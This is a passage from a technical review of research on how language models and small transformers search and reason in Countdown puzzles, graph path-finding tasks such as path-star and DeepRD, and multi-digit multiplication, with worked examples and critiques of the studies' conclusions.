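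On puzzles with more than four numbers, every prompting method tested scored below 10%. In the Tree of Thoughts runs, between 68% and 95% of the errors, depending on the model, came from ending at the wrong number or using a number that wasn't available. The second mistake is a failure to keep track of which numbers were left. The best method avoided both mistakes by having the model write a search program. It needed fewer than five calls to the model for the whole set of puzzles, and every solution it returned was correct.

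### Training on written searches

In Tree of Thoughts, the program rather than the model determines when to return to an earlier position. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a model to do this itself. They argue that language models train mostly on finished work, which rarely includes a mistake followed by a recovery. To supply such examples, they ran 12 simple search strategies on 500,000 four-number puzzles and wrote out each search as text, including the wrong turns.

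The following trace is a simplified version of this format. The puzzle, from *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), is to make 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97.

```
97 - 40 = 57    left: 11, 14, 57
11 + 14 = 25    left: 25, 57
57 - 25 = 32    not 19
57 + 25 = 82    not 19
back to: 11, 14, 57
14 - 11 = 3     left: 3, 57
57 / 3 = 19     target reached
```

Adding 11 and 14 leads to a dead end, because multiplying or dividing 57 and the resulting 25 also misses 19. A clean solution would contain only the first line of the trace and the last two. The trace records the current numbers, the comparison with the target and the return to an earlier position. It gives no reason for trying one move before another, so the model has to learn which moves to try first from many examples.

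Gandhi and colleagues trained one model from scratch on the searches and another on clean solutions to the same puzzles. The first solved 51.27% of new puzzles and the second 25.73%, even though only 57% of the searches ended in a solution, giving the first model 285,000 correct examples and the second 500,000. The model trained on searches also had to do its own arithmetic, and it made about two calculation errors per trace. Further training that rewarded correct answers let it solve 36% of previously unsolved puzzles, including some that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

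To write "back to" at the right moment, the model must recognise a dead end, which can be very difficult. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* wrongly presents 6 × 75 = 450 as a dead end in its example, which is to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. The solver can still reach the target from there, since 450 − 50 ÷ (3 − 10 ÷ 10) = 425. Confirming that the five remaining numbers can't make the target would mean checking up to 233,280 ways of continuing.

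The same study trained a very small model on traces of this kind. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal values predicted better than chance whether the current position could still reach the target and whether the final answer would be right. For the final answer, the classifier's score rose to about 0.94 by the end of the trace, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The above-chance scores near the start are more interesting, because by the end the text itself reveals much of the outcome.

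The researchers then strengthened this signal while the model was writing. In the most successful main test, this corrected 5 of 256 answers and spoiled 3 or 4 others. The model held information about whether it was on course, but strengthening that information did not improve its moves.

### One long search or many short attempts

In the comparison by Gandhi and colleagues, the model trained on searches could try many combinations in one long text, while the other model had a single attempt. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) removed this imbalance in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* by giving both kinds of model the same amount of computation. The backtracking model, trained on written searches, produced one text of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model, trained only on correct solutions, made many separate short attempts, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right.

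On four-number Countdown the direct model won at every budget. On difficult Sudoku grids the backtracking model won.

Qin and colleagues traced the Countdown result to the training texts, which all came from *depth-first search*, a strategy that follows one sequence of moves to its end before trying another. The backtracking model copied this strategy, including its poor choices, and made most of its mistakes on the puzzles where the strategy also failed. The direct model had no strategy to copy and found a better one. Of the puzzles it could solve, it solved most within ten attempts.

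The traces were also too detailed. When Qin and colleagues left out one intermediate step, so that the model had to work out the last move internally, the backtracking model did about as well as the direct one. Long traces also take more compute, because the model must attend to all the earlier text to generate each new token.

Sudoku differs partly because its puzzles take more steps. A Countdown attempt with four numbers is only three equations long, so starting again wastes little. The Sudoku grids had about 60 empty cells, and starting again discards every cell filled correctly before the mistake. The training texts were also better for Sudoku, since the search program solved 98% of the grids but only 57% of the Countdown puzzles.

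The advantage of many short attempts depends on having an outside checker to pick out the correct one. Countdown and Sudoku both allow such a checker, but Stechly and colleagues gained almost nothing from 15 attempts without one.

After reinforcement learning on the same puzzles, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the test set, compared with 57% for the original search program, and its searches no longer resembled the program's. The direct model also improved, solving 82 of 200 puzzles on its first attempt, but it could already solve all 82 within 64 attempts before this training. Its answers had become so similar that extra attempts now added little. Training on written searches may therefore be more useful as a starting point for reinforcement learning than on its own.

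Before reinforcement learning, increasing the backtracking model's size from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not improve its performance on Countdown, which stayed near the limit set by its training texts.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, trained 54 models of different depths and widths on Countdown searches. When the models numbered every token from the start of the text, networks with more layers beat wider ones in all 18 comparisons at the two larger sizes, by up to 11 percentage points. When the models instead encoded the distance between tokens, the gap shrank to less than one point. The wide networks may therefore have done worse mainly because they processed the same piece of search less well when it appeared at a different place in the text, not because they had too few layers.

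### Plans that fail at the last equation

A model that writes only a solution, with no search, has to get the first equation right. In the example above, 97 − 40 = 57 is useful because 14 − 11 = 3 and 57 ÷ 3 = 19. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* points out that the model needs to choose this overall form, one difference divided by another, before it writes anything.

The model learns little about this from ordinary training, which teaches it to predict each token of a correct solution from the correct tokens before it. By the last equation, the text already contains 57, 3 and the target 19, so the model can fill in the division without planning. The first equation is far harder to predict because the model would have to solve the whole puzzle to choose among 36 moves. The model can become very good at the easy predictions while learning only what a first equation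 usually looks like.

When the model works alone, the flaw appears late in its solution. It might write 97 − 40 = 57 and 11 + 14 = 25, which are both correct, and then 57 − 25 = 19, which is false but gives the puzzle's target number. The path-star task, a graph puzzle, isolates the same weakness.

One remedy is to make the network's internal state at each token carry information about later tokens. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a small second network during training. The second network takes the main network's current state and the next token, predicts the main network's next state, and repeats this for several tokens. The main network learns to form states from which later ones can be predicted, and the second network is not needed after training. In tests that included reasoning and planning, models trained this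 way did significantly better than those trained only to predict the next token.

Diffusion models start with a rough draft of the whole answer and revise it repeatedly, so they can still change the first equation after drafting the last. In *Beyond Autoregression* (2024), diffusion models beat models trained to predict the next token at all three sizes of Countdown, and their advantage grew with difficulty.

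*LaDiR* (2025) applies diffusion to a language model's internal representation of its reasoning. On puzzles with four numbers, it beat an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the same puzzles by more than 25% on a single attempt. With five numbers, it beat the next-token models by nearly 30%. Allowing 100 attempts did not close the five-number gap, so bad luck with the first equation does not fully explain the next-token models' lower scores.

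Revising a whole draft can't be the full explanation, though, because *LaDiR* also beat LLaDA, another diffusion model with the same size and fine-tuning, by more than 20% on the four-number puzzles. That leaves LLaDA only slightly ahead of Llama.

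## Finding a path through a graph

Number puzzles combine search with arithmetic, so a model can fail at either one. Graph problems leave out the arithmetic. The question usually states every arrow in the graph, and the solver only has to follow arrows and decide which branch to take. Researchers test already trained language models on these problems, and also train small transformers solely on them to see what kind of search the network can learn.

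### The connectivity task and lookahead

In the *connectivity task*, a model receives a list of arrows, a start node and a goal node, and has to determine whether a path leads from the start to the goal. Many tests also require the path itself, or just its first step. An ordinary program solves the task in time proportional to the size of the graph. Simple deduction has the same structure. An arrow can stand for "if Alice is a mammal, then Alice is warm-blooded", and a path from one statement to another then proves that the first implies the second.

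*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim and He, 2024) measures the difficulty of a path-finding problem by its *lookahead*, the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to know which next step leads to the goal. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calculates lookahead with a search that records which first step led to each node. The search stops when it reaches the goal, or earlier if every node it is still following came from the same first step.

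In a chain, each node has one arrow to the next, so the start has only one outgoing arrow. One round is enough to identify the correct first step, so the lookahead of any chain is 1, even if the goal is a thousand arrows away.

The five-arrow graph from the start of this report has arrows from A to B, A to C, B to D, C to E, and E to F. With A as the start and F as the goal, the search goes as follows.

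| Round | Nodes reached | First step that led there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B and C | B for B, C for C |
| 2 | D and E | B for D, C for E |
| 3 | F | C |

The lookahead is 3. Without the arrow from B to D, it would be 2, because B would be a dead end and only the branch through C would continue to the second round. It would stay at 2 even if the path from C to F were hundreds of arrows long. Lookahead therefore measures how hard it is to choose the first step, not how much work it takes to follow the rest of the path.

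Saparov and colleagues count slightly differently. They take the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong path, whichever is shorter. This gives 2 for the original five-arrow graph.

### Large graphs with short paths

The number of nodes is a poor guide to lookahead. NLGraph, a set of graph problems from 2023, sorts its connectivity questions into easy, medium and hard by node count. The hard graphs have at least 26 nodes, and each possible link exists with a probability of at least 0.3. For random graphs of this kind, the average distance between two nodes is roughly

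(ln N − γ) ÷ ln(pN) + ½,

where N is the number of nodes, p is the probability of a link, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. With N = 26 and p = 0.3, this gives 2.681 ÷ 2.054 + 0.5, or about 1.805. Lookahead can't exceed the distance to the goal, so Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that the expected lookahead of the hard set is below about 1.8.

The graphs are so dense that few nodes are far apart. A node in the smallest of them has seven or eight neighbours on average, and about 93% of pairs are either neighbours or share a neighbour.

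On this set, OpenAI's o3-mini found a correct path for 99% of the questions and DeepSeek's R1 for 96%. Two models without reasoning training, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, scored 79% and 75%. In 2023 the best prompting method reached 83% with an older OpenAI model, but the task was only to determine whether a path existed. The reasoning models can find short paths in a list of about a hundred links. The questions rarely require deep search, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models can do it.

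### DeepRD

In October 2025, Rameshkumar and colleagues released the Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD), which fixes each graph's lookahead in advance. To build a graph with lookahead L, their program first creates a correct path of L arrows. It then adds wrong branches of about the same length, all leaving from the start node, so a solver must follow the branches nearly to the end to tell them apart. Next it attaches extra nodes and arrows, undoing any addition that would lower the lookahead. Finally, it shuffles the node numbers and confirms that only one path leads to the goal.

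The lookaheads range from 2 to 800, and the start node has 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches. There are ten graphs for each combination. DeepRD contains 2,220 problems, including a set of simple chains and a version in ordinary language.

The models had to write out a complete path, and one always existed. Every model's accuracy fell abruptly to zero as the lookahead grew. This drop came later for R1 and o3-mini than for V3 and GPT-4o. For R1 and o3-mini, it came at a lookahead of around 100 to 200, and sooner when there were more branches. The researchers could afford to run the larger o3 only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it solved one in ten graphs with two branches and none of the others.

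Running out of space doesn't explain this. R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their token limits, and their responses became shorter as the lookahead grew.

For the version in ordinary language, the program turns each node into an invented adjective and each arrow into a sentence such as "If someone is cetgu, they are imuack." The model is told that one adjective describes Fae and must name only the next step in a proof that another does too. This should be easier than writing the whole path, but the reasoning models began to fail much earlier, at lookaheads between 10 and 64.

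Because each answer names only one step, a solver can also score by guessing. Picking one of B branches at random is right with probability 1/B, and accuracy at large lookaheads settled near one half for two branches and one quarter for four. The full o3 also fell to about chance at lookaheads of 300 and 512, despite writing many tokens. GPT-4o was probably guessing, since it wrote fewer than ten tokens per answer on average, but it appeared to be the best model at this task because models that tried to reason and got lost scored lower.

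How much these limits matter depends on the problem. The 99th percentile of lookahead is 100 both in a large graph of Wikidata facts and in a combined collection of 24 other real graphs. Rameshkumar and colleagues found mathematical proofs more worrying, since half of those they examined have more than about 16 lines. They count each line as one unit of lookahead, which overstates the lookahead because many lines follow from the previous one without any real choice.

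### Missed arrows

DeepRD's chains have no branches, so they test whether a model can follow a path without having to choose one. The model only has to find the arrow that begins at the current node, move along it, and repeat. The models did much better on chains than on graphs with two branches, but they still failed on the longest chains, which had up to 1,536 steps.

When the prompt instead listed the arrows of these chains in path order, all the models were nearly perfect. The answer was as long as before, so neither its length nor the token limit can have caused the earlier failures. In an ordered list the next arrow is always the next item, whereas in a shuffled list the model has to find it among hundreds of others. Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by their reasoning ability. A narrower conclusion fits the results better, namely that the models could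 follow a long path but could not reliably find the right arrow in a shuffled list many hundreds of times in a row.

R1's written reasoning suggests the same conclusion. The researchers read its traces on graphs with three branches and lookaheads of at least 300 and sorted the errors by hand. They examined 20 cases in which R1 answered that no path existed and 20 in which it gave a wrong path. Some traces contain more than one kind of error.

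| Error | "No path" answers | Wrong paths |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks a needed arrow that was already stated | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Overlooks an arrow out of the start node | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Invents an arrow | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In one trace, R1 looked for arrows leaving node 220, found the one to node 723, and wrote that it was the only one, which removed the correct branch from the search. R1 explored the remaining branches without further mistakes, but because of this one error it concluded that the goal was unreachable. In 11 of the 20 wrong paths, R1 overlooked a real arrow and then invented another to complete the route.

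These 40 traces come from one model and were chosen from problems far beyond its abilities, but they suggest that many apparent search failures are failures to find information in the prompt.

If so, models should do better when a tool looks up the arrows for them. *GraphWalk* (2026) gives a model a small set of general-purpose tools for exploring a graph one step at a time, instead of putting the whole graph in the prompt. With these tools, models solved mazes that they couldn't solve from the prompt alone. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lookup, because the tools also show the model the maze in small pieces.

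### Long graphs in 2026

R1 and o3 are now old models. The best evidence on newer ones comes from GraphWalks, a test that OpenAI introduced in 2025 and that is unrelated to the tools just described. It fills the prompt with a directed graph whose nodes have long random names. In the breadth-first search task, the model must list every node at a given distance from a starting node. In the "parents" task, it only has to list the nodes with an arrow into a given node, which takes one hop.

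Anthropic published the following results in June 2026. They are F1 scores out of 100, which fall if the model leaves out correct nodes or includes wrong ones.

| Task and prompt length | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 256,000 tokens | 99.96 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1 million tokens | 97.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| Breadth-first search, 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
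| Breadth-first search, 1 million tokens | 79.4 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

At 256,000 tokens, about the length of two or three novels, Mythos 5 made almost no mistakes on the one-hop task. Its lower score on breadth-first search must therefore come mainly from having to take several hops and keep track of the nodes it finds. The same inference doesn't hold for GPT-5.5 at a million tokens, because it already lost more than 40 points on a single hop. The comparison between companies is less certain than the comparison between tasks, because the GPT-5.5 figures are OpenAI's own, while Anthropic reworded the breadth-first question and corrected the scoring for its models.

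Breadth-first search doesn't require the model to choose a branch, because it has to follow all of them. GraphWalks therefore tests how well a model retrieves and holds information, and it makes problems harder mainly by lengthening the prompt. It doesn't show how these models would do on a DeepRD graph with a lookahead of 800. It also doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists a programming test under long context instead of GraphWalks.

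### The path-star argument

Whether training caused a model's errors can't be determined from the finished model's errors alone. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced the *path-star task* to study training directly. A path-star graph consists of several arms of equal length that meet only at a start node. The model receives the graph's directed edges in random order, the start node, and a goal node at the end of one arm, and has to write out that arm. Small models fail this task even after training on hundreds of thousands of examples.

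In one small example, node 4 is the start and the arms are 4 → 8 → 2 → 7, 4 → 5 → 10 → 6, and 4 → 9 → 1 → 3. If the goal is 7, the answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. The only difficult part is choosing 8 over 5 and 9. This requires no trial and error, because each node after 4 has just one arrow leading into it. A solver can trace back from 7 to 2 to 8 to 4, then write the path in reverse.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that ordinary training prevents a model from learning this:

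1. Language models learn by *teacher forcing*: as in the Countdown training described earlier, they predict each token from the correct earlier tokens of the answer.
2. This gives every node after the first choice an easy rule. Once the model sees 4 and 8, it only has to find the arrow that starts at 8 to predict 2. It can ignore the goal.
3. After the model has learned the rule, it predicts all these nodes correctly. They then provide no further signal that could teach it to trace a path back from the goal.
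4. The node right after the start still requires the whole trace, and it gives an all-or-nothing signal. A model that gets some steps of the trace right and one wrong will still name the wrong node, so it gets no credit for partial progress. If a trace has five steps and the network could learn any of ten operations for each, only one of 100,000 combinations works.

The model therefore learns to pick an arm at random and follow it perfectly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the easy rule the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unconscious cues. The model goes wrong at the first real choice, so this failure differs from the familiar one in which small errors accumulate over a long answer.

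The researchers tested the argument on two sizes of GPT-2 and on Mamba, which isn't a transformer, using 200,000 graphs per experiment. The models learned their training graphs perfectly. On new graphs with the same number and length of arms, they were right about 1/d of the time, where d is the number of arms. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models followed its arm to the end in nearly every case, whether or not it led to the goal. This confirms that the models had learned the easy rule.

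The next experiment took the rule away through *teacherless* training, in which the model sees identical dummy tokens in place of the earlier parts of the answer and has to predict every node from the question alone. Most of these models couldn't learn even the training graphs, but some solved the task on some of the smaller graphs, including the first choice. The successful models learned the nodes nearest the goal first and worked backwards, as expected from the argument. Training with teacher forcing also worked when the model had to write the path from goal to start, even for models trained from scratch.

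### When the task becomes learnable

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) counts successes for teacherless training in only 5 of the 15 reported settings. He also had models predict only the first node after the start. This removes the easy rule, since there are no later nodes to predict, but all the models still failed. So the rule doesn't directly block learning. At most, it uses up the training signal from the later nodes. It remains unclear why the goal alone is too little to learn from.

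Frydenlund found two further sources of difficulty. One is that the arrows are shuffled. When he kept the arrows of each arm together and put the question before the graph, every model he trained learned the task. That success proves little, though, because the first node always appears a fixed distance before the goal in the text, so the model can find it by position alone.

The other source is the small amount of training data. Even for two arms of four arrows, with node labels from 1 to 100, more than 10¹⁷ graphs are possible. A model trained on a few million of them can easily learn coincidental patterns. Frydenlund countered this by training on the same graph several times with different goals, so that only the goal could account for the different answers. With this change, a transformer in which every token can attend to both earlier and later tokens solved the task in at least 10 of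 11 runs, for every number of arms from two to five. Standard language models, in which tokens can't attend to later ones, still failed.

A few months later, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got standard models to learn the task too. They could not learn the unmodified version, even on graphs of nine nodes with unlimited new examples, but any one of several small changes made it learnable. One was to hide or replace some of the earlier answer nodes during training. Another was to train the model to rank all the upcoming nodes on the path in order, above the nodes of the other arms.

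His explanation is that these changes break the task into easier pieces. In the example above, suppose training hides the 8 in 4, 8, 2, 7. The model then has to trace back one arrow from the goal to predict 2, and two arrows to predict 8. Predicting the later nodes becomes a simpler version of the hard choice, and the model can learn these predictions in turn. The original task is hard to learn because the path-star graph is so simple that it offers nothing between the trivial lookup and the full trace.

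Bachmann and Nagarajan had suggested that teacher forcing might also stop models from learning to plan stories, where the writer has to settle the backstory before introducing the conflict it will help resolve. They didn't test this, and Frydenlund calls the general claim unfounded, or at least extremely limited. Bachmann and Nagarajan's account of the original task holds up better, since hiding the answer helps, as they said it would. But the task can also become learnable with the easy rule left in place, so the rule isn't the whole cause.

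*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) still describes path-star as a task that next-token training can't learn even with enough data. That is accurate for the original version of the task, but too strong as a general claim about next-token training, since several of Frydenlund's successful models used it.

Other researchers have since used path-star graphs to test new training methods, with mixed results:

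- *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trains a model to rank tokens by how soon they will appear. On graphs with five arms of length five, this was the only method with perfect accuracy. Models trained to predict several exact future tokens at once failed, so predicting further ahead isn't enough in itself.
- *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps teacher forcing and changes the training text instead, so that information about later parts of the path also appears earlier. Larger models became better at planning ahead with this method.
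- Teoh and colleagues, whose method trains a network's internal state to carry information about later tokens, returned to a fixed set of 200,000 graphs. Some earlier studies had generated new graphs for every batch, which is easier. Two rival methods therefore did worse in their tests than in the original papers.

Frydenlund's own methods became less effective as he added arms or made them longer. None of this work shows that a model can learn to trace long arms without writing anything down. A reasoning model can instead write the path backwards from the goal in its chain of thought and then reverse it.

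### Training a transformer to search

Path-star graphs all have the same shape. Saparov and colleagues asked whether a transformer can learn to search graphs in general, and found that this depends heavily on the training examples. They trained a small six-layer network to predict the next node on the path to a goal, using 883 million graphs of up to 41 nodes. As in Frydenlund's first successful models, every token could attend to every other. They compared three kinds of training graph.

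*Naive* graphs had arrows placed at random. Most had a lookahead of 1 or 2, for the same reason that NLGraph's do, and the network trained on them did poorly at a lookahead of 5 even though some of its training graphs had that lookahead. *Star* graphs had arms of varying number and length. The network trained on them did reasonably well when wrong branches were long, but less well on naive graphs. *Balanced* graphs had every lookahead equally often, and simple rules of thumb gave no advantage on them. The network trained on them was nearly perfect on all three kinds.

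The task behind the star result differed from Bachmann and Nagarajan's, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The model had freer attention, and its training set mixed arms of many lengths. Frydenlund argues that such changes provide easier subproblems that the original task lacks, because a network can learn to trace short arms before long ones.

Saparov and colleagues then examined how the trained network found its answers. They changed its attention weights one at a time and noted which changes lowered the answer's score. They also altered parts of the input to work out what information each important attention operation used. They repeated this for 2,000 graphs and found that the network used the same method on almost all of them. They did not find this method in an untrained network.

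The method is *path merging*. At each node's position in the text, the network stores the set of nodes reachable from that node. Suppose node 1 already has 3 in its set, and node 3 has 5. The next layer copies node 3's set into node 1's, which now contains 5 as well. The layer does this for all nodes at once, so the network doesn't try branches one by one. Because each merge can join two sets of equal reach, the distance covered can in principle double with every layer.

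The network learned a real search method, but one fitted to the sizes in its training data. It often merged smaller sets than it could have, because it had more layers than its training graphs required. This probably explains why a network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing larger.

The task was much harder to learn on larger graphs. For each maximum graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 networks that differed only in their random starting values. As the maximum graph size grew, the share of networks that learned the task fell towards zero. Making the networks bigger didn't help. For graphs of up to 31 nodes, the researchers found no relation between a network's size and the amount of training it needed.

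They also had networks write out the search one step at a time, giving them the list of nodes visited so far and asking for the next one. This was easier to learn and needed only three or four layers, whatever the size of the graph. But these networks also struggled as graphs grew, and making the networks larger again did not reduce the computation needed.

Saparov and colleagues conclude that larger transformers with standard training will not learn to search robustly, but their evidence is thin. The networks were tiny, with internal states of 16 numbers in the main experiments, and the researchers acknowledge that much larger models or a gradual increase in difficulty might succeed. R1 later solved DeepRD graphs with well over 100 nodes by writing out its steps, although it too had a limit. There is better evidence that models trained on random examples learn shallow search, because deep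 problems are rare among those examples.

### Connectivity learned from training examples

In all these tests the model can read the arrows in the prompt. A model can also pick up connections during training, as when it learns that one event causes another. Roy and Saparov (2025) studied this case in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*. Each training example paired two nodes with a label for whether a path led from one to the other, and the networks never saw a list of arrows. They then had to answer for pairs they hadn't seen.

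The networks did well on *grid graphs*, where every node has a position on a grid and arrows run only in the direction of increasing coordinates. For example, a path leads from (1, 1) to (3, 2) because neither coordinate decreases, but none leads from (3, 1) to (1, 2). A network that learns each node's coordinates can therefore answer every question by comparing them, without following any arrows. Grids with more dimensions were harder to learn, and bigger networks did better.

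The networks did worse on graphs made of separate chains, especially when there were many chains, and using bigger networks brought no comparable improvement. Roy and Saparov attribute this to the lack of a convenient set of coordinates, but two coordinates per node are enough to tell which nodes are connected. One isn't enough, because it would place all the nodes on a single line, where any two would seem to be connected. For the chains A → B → C and D → E → F, the positions (1, 4), (2, 5), (3, 6) and (4, 1), (5, 2), (6, 3) work. Moving along a chain raises both coordinates, while moving between chains always lowers one of them. The same construction works for any number of chains, so these graphs are two-dimensional grids by Roy and Saparov's own definition.

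The difficulty must therefore lie in finding such coordinates during training. One likely reason is that an example from one chain gives no information about the order of nodes in another, so the network has to learn each chain almost from scratch. This would fit their finding that, with the number of chains fixed, the networks did better on larger graphs, whose longer chains supply more examples of each chain's order.

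## Multi-digit multiplication and word problems: following a procedure or matching familiar pieces

Small transformers can learn a real method for searching graphs, but it stops working just beyond the sizes in their training data. Long multiplication raises the same problem without any search, because the school method fixes every step. A model that has learned this method should be able to multiply numbers of any length if it has room to write out the steps, while a model that has only learned pieces of calculations from its training data should fail when a product needs a piece it hasn't seen.

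Dziri and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers solve multi-step problems in part by matching familiar pieces, without necessarily developing a systematic way to solve them. They called this "linearized subgraph matching". A subgraph is a part of a computation graph, such as the steps that lead to one carry, and "linearized" means written out as a line of text. The researchers tested transformers on multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a task of picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two adjacent numbers.

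### Inside and outside the trained sizes

In early 2023, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right and ChatGPT got 55%. Accuracy fell to near zero on larger products. To test whether too little training on multiplication explained the errors, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on it. They listed all the products up to three digits by three or four digits by two, about 1.8 million in total, and held out 10% for validation and 10% for testing. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on the test products of these sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones.

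Another version of GPT-3 learned from step-by-step solutions to multiplication problems of up to three digits by two. The solutions showed each pair of digits being multiplied, each carry, and the addition of the partial products. This version also did almost perfectly on problems of the sizes it was trained on and failed on larger ones. Much longer training, which cost $50,000 without the written steps and $40,000 with them, made no difference.

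The near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how GPT-3 found its answers. When it was trained without the working, its training set contained about 80% of all the products of those sizes. Unless the split kept reversed pairs together, a test question such as 672 × 384 would usually have had its reverse, 384 × 672, in the training set.

The failures on larger products are more informative, but the format of the working may have contributed to them. The last line of the working added all the partial products in one step, and a model trained on two-digit multipliers had never needed to add more than two. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a similar step was the main reason a network with about 10.6 million parameters scored 0% on multi-digit products. The network split 983 × 43 into (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3) and handled the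 one-digit products and the zeros correctly, but the format required it to add up to nine terms at once.

### Why the first and last digits come out right

A wrong product often begins and ends correctly. The table works out 672 × 384 one column at a time.

| Digit of the answer | Products of input digits | Total with carry | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
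| Tens | 2 × 8 + 7 × 4 | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 2 × 3 + 7 × 8 + 6 × 4 | 86 + 4 = 90 | 0 | 9 |
| Thousands | 7 × 3 + 6 × 8 | 69 + 9 = 78 | 8 | 7 |
| Ten thousands | 6 × 3 | 18 + 7 = 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Hundred thousands | none | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The product of 672 and 384 is 258,048. Its last digit depends only on 2 × 4. Its first digit is easy to guess, because multiplying a three-digit number that begins with 6 by one that begins with 3 gives a result between 180,000 and 280,000, and about 89% of these products begin with 2. The thousands digit is much harder because it depends on eight of the nine digit products, either directly or through carries. A model that had learned only the easy regularities might answer 251,648, which is wrong in the thousands and hundreds digits.

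Dziri and colleagues measure these regularities with *relative information gain*. For an output digit Y and some input digits X, it is

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) ÷ H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty (entropy) about Y and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. A value of 0 means that X is no help, and 1 means that X settles Y completely. For three-digit numbers, the two last digits give a value of 1.00 for the last digit of the product but only 0.10 for the digit before it. The two first digits give 0.79 for the first digit of the product and 0.09 for the second. As these values suggest, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 got the outer digits right far more often than the whole answer.

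Information gain does not fully predict which digits models get right. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which models could identify the first digit of a product but failed on the last, although the last has the higher information gain. Information gain measures how much the inputs reveal about a digit, not how easily a network can extract that information. A model writing from left to right also generates the last digit after several others that may be wrong.

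### Errors in the working

Written working makes it possible to check each node of the computation graph separately. Dziri and colleagues call a node fully correct if its value, its calculation and everything before it are right, and they sort the others into three kinds of error. Suppose that a model multiplies 7 × 49 and makes all three:

- It writes 7 × 9 = 64. This is a *local error*, a wrong calculation from correct inputs.
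- It takes 4 as the last digit of 64. This is a *propagation error*, a correct calculation from a wrong input.
- It gives the answer as 343, although the digits it has written make 344. This is a *restoration error*, a correct value from an incorrect calculation.

In tests of GPT-4 and the retrained GPT-3, almost all nodes near the start of the graph were fully correct, but the share fell towards zero in later layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models could perform single steps but failed to combine them. The counts are weak evidence for this, because any solver that makes occasional errors would produce the same pattern. In the eleven-node graph of 7 × 49, a single mistake in 7 × 9 can spoil the six nodes that depend on it. They also derive bounds on how quickly such errors can ruin a long calculation.

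Dziri and colleagues see the frequent restoration errors in the logic puzzles and the number-picking task as a sign of memorisation. But many of the values in the number-picking task are yes or no, so a wrong calculation can easily give the right value by luck.

The version of GPT-3 trained on written working mostly failed at four-digit by two-digit products, a size not included in that training. When it did answer correctly, the working contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. Most of its correct answers therefore can't have depended entirely on the written steps, and luck is a poor explanation for them. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the products appeared in GPT-3's original training data. The model could also have worked out part of the answer internally, and the written text alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

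### From correlation to mechanism

The most direct evidence for matching comes from Dziri and colleagues, who counted how often the pieces of each test problem had appeared in the training data. Each piece was the *full computation* of a node, meaning the node together with everything that leads to it. In 7 × 49, the full computation of the sum 34 consists of the digits 7, 4 and 9, the products 63 and 28, the carry 6 and the sum itself. The same piece occurs in 7 × 149. The pieces of correctly solved problems had appeared significantly more often than those of problems the model got wrong.

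This correlation doesn't establish that the model was matching pieces. A product like 300 × 200 consists mostly of zeros, so its pieces appear in many other products, but it is also easy to compute for anyone who knows the method. A pupil who followed the method and sometimes made mistakes would show a similar correlation. Dziri and colleagues had no access to the models' internal values and acknowledge that they could establish only a correlation between what a model writes and the text before it.

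To isolate matching, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, replaced arithmetic with random lookup tables, which leave no general rule to learn. They count two pieces of input as interchangeable if the training examples show them producing the same output when the rest of the input is the same. A learner that relies solely on swapping interchangeable pieces can answer a new question only if a series of swaps turns that question into a training example.

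Small transformers behaved as this account predicts. Their accuracy rose with the number of training contexts that supported a swap, and stayed at chance on questions that no series of swaps could reach. The networks also stored interchangeable pieces close together, grouped by the intermediate result they shared. Successful matching therefore produced something much like an intermediate result, so it differs less from following a procedure than it first appears to.

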